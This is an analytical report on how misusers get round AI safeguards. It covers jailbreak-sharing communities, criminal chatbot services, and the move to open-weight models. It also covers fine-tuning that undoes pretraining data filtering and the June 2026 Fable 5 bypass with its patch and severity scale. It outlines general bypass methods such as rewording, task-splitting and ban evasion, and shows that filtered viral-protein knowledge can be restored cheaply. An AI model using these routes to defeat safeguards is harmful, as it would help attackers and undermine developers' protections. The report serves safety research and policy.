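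To show displacement among misusers, researchers would need to see one kind of misuse fall on a model after its developer strengthened the safeguards against it, then rise soon afterwards on models with weaker safeguards. Other kinds of misuse, where the safeguards hadn't changed, should not shift in the same way. Ideally, investigators would also trace some of the same people from one model to the other, which they can't do from jailbreak prices alone. If misuse of the weaker models didn't rise, most of the blocked users had probably given up. The improvement in Grok's biology safeguards could be used to test for displacement if several developers compared their records from before and after it.

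Models with weak safeguards can stay on sale for a long time. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time against the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developer had not patched an old weakness, so a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked without any changes.

FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard based on defences that some developers already use. If every developer met it, the weakest models would be harder to jailbreak. Gleave expects that if all American developers adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. A standard for hosted models would therefore leave a gap unless developers of open-weight models also added protections that still work after someone downloads the model, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

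## What misusers do when a model refuses

When a model refuses a harmful request, the user can reword it, split the task into harmless-looking parts, open a new account if the developer has banned them, or buy a jailbreak from someone else. They can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards or do the job without AI. Paid testers mostly keep trying on the same model, so evidence about the other options has to come from people who misuse models for their own ends. Researchers have found some of these people on public websites and criminal forums, and developers have found others among their own users.

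### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the first large record of jailbreaking outside the laboratory. It covers 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks.

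At least 803 accounts shared jailbreaks, and 632 of them did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. The most prolific posted 36 over 250 days. Those 28 accounts made up 3.5% of the total and supplied roughly 18% of the jailbreaks, so most of the jailbreaks came from other accounts.

Many of the jailbreaks were variations on each other. Shen and colleagues sorted them by wording into 131 families, about nine in ten of which had fewer than nine members. On average, two accounts posted the jailbreaks in a small family over 42 days, while 24 accounts posted those in a larger family over 208 days. These periods measure how long people kept posting the jailbreaks, not necessarily how long the jailbreaks worked.

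Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, where the developer might notice it.

Shen and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT. The table shows how often the model answered questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited.

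| Version | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak, large families | Best jailbreak, large families | Best jailbreak, small families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 87% |

The first column is high because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered without a jailbreak. By November, an average jailbreak from a large family was less successful than asking directly. The model refused even to add one and one when the question came with one of the blocked jailbreaks, so the new safeguard was probably responding to the jailbreak's wording rather than to the question.

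This patch was slow and narrow, but it worked fairly well. The jailbreaks were still almost as effective in June, when some had been circulating for five months. The researchers then reworded the blocked jailbreaks automatically, raising the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, still well below the rate in March. Obscure jailbreaks survived better than popular ones. Three of the 129 that the researchers sampled from small families still worked more than 80% of the time.

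Many of the people who posted these jailbreaks were probably hobbyists, and the posts don't show what anyone did with the answers. The evidence about criminals starts a few months later.

### The first criminal AI services

In 2023 criminals began selling access to chatbots that would answer harmful requests. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious chatbots from that year. Fourteen were services advertised on criminal markets and forums. Users had set up the other 198 on two public hosting platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. Almost all of them could write malicious code, and some could write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords and similar details.

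The services cost up to $199 a month. WormGPT, the best known, charged €109 a month and took in $28,325 in just under two months, the equivalent of about 240 monthly subscriptions. That was a good income for one seller, but it suggests a small market.

The researchers successfully bought seven services, but the sellers of WormGPT and two others took their payment and never gave them access. Customers can hardly complain to the police, so the risk of being cheated raises the amount they can expect to spend on a bypass.

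The sellers used other developers' models. Some put a jailbreak in front of a commercial model such as GPT-3.5, and others used an open-weight model with no safeguards. By March 2024 only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two when their websites closed. The researchers don't attribute any of the five failures to a patch. Of the 25 adverts they had found, 24 were still up, so anyone counting adverts would have overestimated the number of working services.

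The chatbots on public platforms lasted longer. The researchers reported them to Poe and FlowGPT in the autumn of 2023, and about three quarters were still available in March 2024. The weak point here was enforcement by the hosting platforms, which a model's developer doesn't control.

### What criminal forums show since then

The market for these services has since shrunk, at least on open forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched a large archive of criminal forum posts for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and read 3,203 of them closely. They later added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

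Forum users have talked less about specialised criminal AI services since early 2024. Many had asked for free access or speculated about what the services could do, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully. When they closed one service, people claiming to be its developers admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could do as well by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

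The discussion then moved to jailbreaking the mainstream models, which also became frustrating. From late 2024, users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. In 2023, one of the five most effective jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection had stayed online for more than 240 days. The comparison is rough because the recent figure comes from users' complaints, and a jailbreak can stay online after it has stopped working. But it suggests that developers now patch public jailbreaks much faster.

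If each jailbreak takes 7 hours to find and lasts a week, someone who relies on jailbreaks all year will have a working one 96% of the time but will need to find about 50. Hughes and colleagues think this effort makes it hard to build a large criminal business on jailbreaks, though a determined person can still get through.

Most offenders on these forums probably don't use jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues did not count how many do, but the main criminal uses they found rarely require one. Users had chatbots fill websites with text to earn advertising money, write messages for romance scams and produce cheap e-books. A classifier can't distinguish a fraudster's friendly message to a stranger from an honest person's.

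Splitting a task into parts is also common, though often for innocent reasons. Forum users with some programming skill broke their projects into ordinary steps because chatbots handle small, clear tasks better. A developer that screens each request separately may see nothing wrong with any of them, even if the finished program helps run a fraud.

Beginners who wanted to hack something usually had an easier option than a jailbreak, because the forums are full of ready-made attack scripts, some of them free. Beginners found these scripts more useful than chatbot code, which they could neither check nor repair. The researchers also found that newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the technical knowledge, which makes a chatbot a poor substitute for a forum.

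Some users bought resold chatbot accounts. The researchers describe a lively trade in these, along with requests for help in evading bans. Many buyers had run into usage limits or wanted a paid subscription for less, rather than having lost an account. In the first half of 2026, the researchers noticed more fraudsters offering to sell access to Claude that they did not have.

Jailbreaking remained a major topic in those months, and the methods became more elaborate. By then, many offenders were also using Claude for everyday coding, which seldom requires a jailbreak.

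Forum evidence is limited because anyone can join these forums, while the most capable criminals often work in private groups. A person with a reliable jailbreak also has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful criminal methods normally lead to a trade in tools and guides, and that they would have expected to see one by now. That argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but less so for spies, who don't need to sell anything.

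### What developers can and cannot see

State operators are more visible to the developers whose models they use. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns in October 2026. In one, Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. In the other, Iranian operators posed as journalists. OpenAI gives its own account in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

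The Russian operators needed little help that a model would refuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material. Antoniuk notes that they used it to produce some fake leaked documents, but much of the centre's published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

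OpenAI rated this campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Safeguards that refuse harmful requests could have done little against it, because a request for a progress report is not harmful. OpenAI also blocks users in Russia, but the operators got around this by connecting through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the paperwork nevertheless helped OpenAI's investigators understand campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Using a hosted model can therefore be risky for offenders even when it never refuses them, since the developer may read what they wrote.

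In August 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) described a group banned earlier, which had promoted pro-Russian messages with AI-written posts and a fake index of national "sovereignty". The Latin American operators described work they had done in May, so their campaign probably wasn't the earlier group starting again under new names after the August ban. As with the £1 slugs on the London Underground, one offence following another is weak evidence of displacement.

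Anthropic's reports have similar limits. The 832 accounts the company analysed belonged to people it had caught, who may be less careful than those it missed. Another Anthropic report, discussed by Hughes and colleagues, described spies using the company's coding assistant to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale. A published rebuttal argued that the spies' attempts often failed. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes, because developers generally keep the underlying data private.

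What a developer can see depends on how the person responds to a refusal or a ban.

| Response | What the developer that refused can see |
|---|---|
| Rewording the request | Each new attempt, though a good disguise may look harmless |
| Splitting the task | The separate parts, but perhaps not their purpose |
| Opening a new account | An apparently new user, unless something links the two accounts |
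| Buying access to a jailbroken model | The seller's account, but usually not the customers |
| Switching to another model | Nothing after the person leaves |
| Doing without AI | Nothing after the person leaves |

A developer can't tell the last two apart. If OpenAI bans a fraudster and he moves to Google's Gemini, only Google can see what he does there, and it may not know that OpenAI banned him. If he downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer, no developer can see what he does with it. Developers could detect some moves between hosted models by comparing records of the people they ban, though this would raise privacy problems when a ban was mistaken.

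### Models that no patch can reach

Some forum users who grew tired of short-lived jailbreaks turned to open-weight models. They share well-established jailbreaks for these models, and those jailbreaks keep working because developers can't patch a downloaded copy.

By early 2024, three of the criminal services in Lin and colleagues' sample had stopped working after OpenAI retired two old models. But FreedomGPT, which appeared to use an open-weight model without safeguards, was still running two months after the retirement.

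Offenders who use open-weight models give up some quality and convenience. The forum users in Hughes and colleagues' study complained that the models they could run themselves were slow, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse answers. These complaints may not apply to the best open-weight models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The models that small-time criminals can run at home are probably much weaker than these two.

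An offender who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one loses only as much capability as the gap between them. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers say that China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it catch up with the United States. If open-weight models get closer to the best hosted ones, more people will find switching easier than jailbreaking. Using a hosted model also leaves a record that investigators can use, which gives a cautious criminal another reason to switch.

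### Filtering the training data

A developer releasing an open-weight model can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it, usually by removing harmful material from the training data. Users then can't extract that knowledge with a clever prompt, because the model never learned it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on text with dangerous biology filtered out. They then tried to undo the effect of the filtering by fine-tuning (training the finished models further on new material). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas other safeguards had generally failed within a few dozen.

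Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported less encouraging results in October 2026 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They tested filtering on ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Scientists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The same ability could help someone modify a virus, so the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data.

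The filtering worked as intended at first. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but remained almost as good with other proteins. The effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

But fine-tuning on proteins from the missing virus families restored the lost performance. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but even the largest took only about $80 of computing, compared with the average of $58 that FAR.AI spent to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Fine-tuning also lasts longer, because a developer can patch a jailbreak but not a retrained copy.

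Besides the $80, an attacker would need the missing data and the knowledge to use it, and a model that predicts protein properties is of little use to someone with no training in biology. These requirements may keep out casual attackers, as the immobiliser kept out joyriders. They offer less protection if one skilled person retrains the model and puts the result online, because everyone else can then download it.

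The two studies may not contradict each other. One measured training steps and the other dollars, and 10,000 steps on a fairly small model may not cost much. The models also learn from different material. It may be easier to restore a few missing virus families than a broad understanding of dangerous biology, though neither study tested this directly.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) still describes strict filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, because other protections are often easier to undo. It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to help justify releasing their models. The ESM-2 results weaken that argument for biological models, at least when misusers have the relevant data.

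### How much misusers copy

The evidence that misusers copy each other is strong. In Lin and colleagues' sample from FlowGPT, 54 people had created the 73 malicious chatbots, which had been used an average of about 10,600 times each, or some 770,000 times in total. One person could account for many of those uses, and some users may only have been curious, but there must have been far more users than creators.

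It is less clear that the innovators are a small group. Almost four in five of the accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023 posted only one, and Lin and colleagues found 182 different jailbreaks behind 200 services and chatbots. If everyone had copied the experts, there should have been far fewer. The families of similar jailbreaks suggest that many people alter existing ones. Ekblom divided offenders into a few researchers and many amateurs who use their methods, but jailbreaking also has a large group of tinkerers in between, presumably because changing a few words is easier than modifying a lock pick.

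Some of the original ideas for jailbreaks probably come from people who aren't criminals. Hughes and colleagues point out that the criminal underground rarely invents new technology and mostly adapts what universities, companies and governments have developed. Criminals may likewise copy jailbreaks that hobbyists and safety researchers publish.

### How many go elsewhere

Partial displacement fits what forum users say, but nobody has measured it. Some frustrated users moved to open-weight models, some looked for new accounts and others went back to ready-made scripts. A few may have stopped altogether. None of the studies followed the same people after a refusal, so the size of each group is unknown. It can't be worked out from totals alone either, as researchers found when police closed websites that sold denial-of-service attacks.

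Hughes and colleagues suggest a different measure, the price that criminals charge for getting round a safeguard. In 2023, for example, one forum seller offered to make fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each. Customers don't care which model makes the picture, so the price reflects the easiest way to make it with any available model. If the price stays the same after one developer improves its safeguards, sellers have probably found another model. If it rises, switching has become harder too. Early in 2026 Grok began producing sexualised images of real people with few restrictions, and anyone who could get a picture that way had no reason to pay a specialist.

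For many forum users, the main alternative to a jailbroken model is still the way they worked before chatbots. A scammer who goes back to copying old messages may reach or convince fewer people, but he can keep running scams, so a refusal prevents only the extra harm the model would have helped him do. A refusal achieves more against someone who could not have attempted the crime without AI, but Hughes and colleagues found very few such people on the forums.

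## One case in detail: the Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

Records of misusers seldom show how the developer responded, but for one episode in June 2026, the dates of both sides' actions are public. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Everyone else got Fable 5, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those skills. When its classifiers block a request, the request goes to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

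### Two claimed bypasses in three days

Within two days, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". The evidence was screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be the model's internal instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, already public information. It also said that Pliny had talked the model out of refusing but had not got past the classifiers, which work separately. Refusal training is also a safeguard, so getting past it can count as a jailbreak in the broad sense, though a much less serious one if the classifiers still work. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier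 on Security, treats the safeguards against cyberattacks as broken but offers no evidence beyond what was already public.

Researchers at Amazon found the second bypass. The fullest outside account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by its founder, Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic had shown her the researchers' paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused their first request but helped them repair the code. They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, working by hand and in several steps.

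In its first statement, Anthropic said only that the model had identified some minor flaws. In a post on 30 June, the company added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. A script that tests a repair usually has to try to trigger the flaw, so Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same output. An official worried about cyberattacks could reasonably call such a test an exploit.

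### The model goes offline

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that kept sending Fable 5 a greeting, and he recorded in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* that the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm Washington time.

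Stan (2026) wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

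Withdrawing a model is the fastest way to close a jailbreak. In the simple model of open time, a developer that needs two weeks to write a patch leaves its model open to the jailbreak for two weeks, but one that withdraws it can cut that to a few hours. Withdrawal also takes the model away from every honest user. Fable 5 was available for only about three of its first 22 days.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports the terms given by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials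 earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so they could test both before release.

### The government's case and its critics

The directive gave no specific details of the government's concern, so outsiders know its reasoning mainly from the press. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, so could the country's adversaries. The worry was reasonable because Anthropic itself thought the underlying model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and two parties had claimed to beat those safeguards within days. Officials could not be sure at first whether a small gap would lead to a larger one. They could also reverse a suspension within weeks, but not a major cyberattack.

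Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same code and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but dozens of security experts, most of whom had not read Amazon's paper, made a similar argument in an open letter on 15 June. They wrote that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws, though "not uniquely good", and that the government had left comparable OpenAI products alone.

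Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on flaws that were already known or that they had planted, and other models could find those flaws too. The test can't rule out that the same technique would have helped Fable 5 find harder flaws that no other public model could. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and nobody has published evidence against this, but officials had less information on 12 June.

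Moussouris rejected the word "bypass". Software defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and she thought Fable 5 had simply done that. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, though the company had chosen to show her the paper.

Some supporters of tighter regulation also objected. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict exports of AI models, but wanted clear rules and a transparent process. He also asked whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision.

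The two sides also disagreed about how much failure is acceptable. Axios, which Willison quotes, reported that perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, and Anthropic suspects the same. Anthropic argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing leading models. An arms race can settle only at a level of loss that both the developer and the authorities will tolerate, and in June 2026 they had not agreed on one.

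### What the patch did

Anthropic's patch was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the company's claims that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The testers were from the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

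The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't show how the classifier would do against a variant. In the laboratory experiment by Peng and colleagues, retrained classifiers did worse against variants than against the attacks they were trained on.

Even a perfect block on the technique would not remove the opportunity, because the model can still find flaws and an attacker needs only one other way of asking that the classifier misses. Similarly, when London Underground modified its ticket machines to reject one kind of false coin, another kind soon appeared. Removing the model's ability to find flaws would close this route, but it would also make the model useless for repairing code.

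Software flaws are also part of the opportunity. Once a programmer repairs one, no attacker can exploit it with any model, jailbroken or not. Moussouris makes this argument in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, where she writes that the danger is the bugs, not the models' abilities. If she is right, a classifier that hinders repairs protects one model but leaves attackers more opportunities elsewhere. Her argument is weaker for flaws that only the most capable model can find, because an attacker with a jailbreak might find them before anyone repairs them.

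The patch may have made little difference in the case that prompted it. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. Someone using Amazon's technique might therefore get much the same help from the older model, unless its safeguards blocked the request. Passing requests to Opus 4.8 is useful mainly against people seeking flaws that are too hard for it to find. This is a kind of displacement designed by the developer, who moves people to a less dangerous tool before they choose one for themselves.

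Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though its post doesn't say how many more. Even a small increase can affect many people, because harmless requests are much more common than attacks. Suppose that out of a million coding requests a day, 100 use the forbidden technique, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 99 of the 100 attacks and block about 5,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each attack. These numbers are made up, but they show why we need to know the rate of false alarms as well as the rate of blocked attacks to judge the classifier.

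Before the patch, Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. By Anthropic's figures, she was too pessimistic about the fix, at least for the exact technique, but Anthropic's own account supports her prediction about defenders. She added in July that attackers had not waited for Fable 5 to return, since they had GPT-5.5 and other capable models.

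### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because developers and officials had no common way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
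|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | One flaw | Many targets or attack types |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
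| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop there and assign level 0. Otherwise, they may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another.

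A jailbreak can become less severe without a patch, because the baseline for capability gain rises as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, assuming nothing else could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

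This makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But if a rival releases an equally skilled model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 may fall to level 0 even though attackers are better off. The scale measures the extra danger from one jailbreak and doesn't measure the total danger from all available models.

Amazon's bypass would presumably also be at level 0, since Anthropic says every model tested could produce the same output. That result would favour Anthropic, which drafted the scale after the dispute. But Anthropic also lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block, so a jailbreak can get something the developer intended to withhold and still fall into the lowest category. Officials who care whether a safeguard holds, and not only whether this failure did harm, might want a second measure.

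Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a jailbreak's capability gain depends on everything else an attacker could use. The basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself, so it stays the same even when other programs turn out to have similar flaws.

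The Frontier Model Forum's framework of November 2026, which Ferreira likens to CVSS, uses much the same criteria as the first three in Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would let researchers compare jailbreaks of different models if different assessors gave the same jailbreak similar scores.

### What people get for reporting a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws, for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. The channel offers no money, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, consider it better than most such schemes. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

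Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by contrast, pays for findings, but researchers must first be accepted and sign an agreement that stops them from discussing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Researchers therefore get either pay or the freedom to publish, depending on what their jailbreak unlocks. The official channel pays nothing for a cyber jailbreak, but a criminal buyer might. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned of this danger where legitimate channels don't pay well.

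Other developers make reporting harder. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google offers buttons for marking a bad answer, but users can't describe how they got it. A willing reporter can shorten the detection stage of the cycle to almost nothing, but only if somebody at the company reads the report.

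Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the reports themselves and have reason to understate their severity, since a serious jailbreak is bad publicity. They support a common severity scale and propose an independent body to receive reports, pass them to every affected developer and publish how long each fix took. Those records would also give researchers much of the data they need to test whether the arms race is settling.

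### The claims of July and December

Fable 5 held up in FAR.AI's tests in July. In early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak for another leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it produced help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's own limited search had found none for that model, which illustrates that a failed search is weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

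Another claim from July led to a complaint in December. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, summarises the account of a security researcher who wrote an article in IEEE Spectrum. The researcher had worked with members of the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates reports of security flaws, and described seven ways of jailbreaking language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher says that Anthropic marked both reports "resolved", but that one of the jailbreaks, called Inception, later worked again with the same prompts, and that the company did not answer emails about it.

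The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), an official record dated 25 April 2025, describes a jailbreak with that name as affecting several companies' services. If it is the same jailbreak, as seems likely, it had been public for more than 19 months by the time of the complaint. The CERT note confirms that the jailbreak existed, but not the researcher's claim that it still works.

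If the claim is true, Anthropic may have closed the report without fixing anything, patched one model and lost the protection in a later one, or considered the answers too harmless to matter. The jailbreaks reportedly produced recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and advice on enriching uranium, but the Greek report doesn't specify which came from Claude. A petrol-bomb recipe would mainly be a failure of refusal training, since Anthropic aims its strongest classifiers at much more serious dangers.

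Losing an old protection would differ from obsolescence because attackers would have learned nothing new. It would be like a shop replacing its doors and forgetting to fit the locks. The complaint is not about the June patch for Fable 5, so it is not evidence that the patch has failed.

### How far one case can go

The June episode resembles one of Killias's breaches, except that the authorities acted on a demonstration rather than a wave of crime. In Killias's account, new technology opens an opportunity for crime, a wave of crime follows, and law or better design later closes the breach. The launch of Fable 5 opened the breach, the government closed it by law three days later, and the new classifier allowed the government to lift the restriction. Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the model to do serious harm. By comparison, the British government introduced its bill against keyless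 car theft only after thieves had begun using electronic devices widely.

The government's 18-day closure also covered only two models from one company, while other models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale. If the reported behaviour was a breach, it existed across the whole market. There may have been a larger breach involving the abilities unique to Mythos, but no published evidence shows that anyone gained access to them.

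This case shows that Anthropic could produce a patch within 18 days, and perhaps sooner, since negotiations took up some of that time, but one case can't show how often patches come that quickly. The company was under far more pressure than usual, with its best models offline and its staff meeting officials in Washington, so a patch for an ordinary jailbreak might take longer. People also know about this case because the government intervened, and the many jailbreaks that developers fix quietly may go differently.

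The attackers were testers from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in defensive security, so the case provides no evidence about displacement. It also omits most of the time detection normally takes, because the researchers wrote up their findings. If a criminal had used the same technique, Anthropic could not have started on a patch until its own monitoring caught him.
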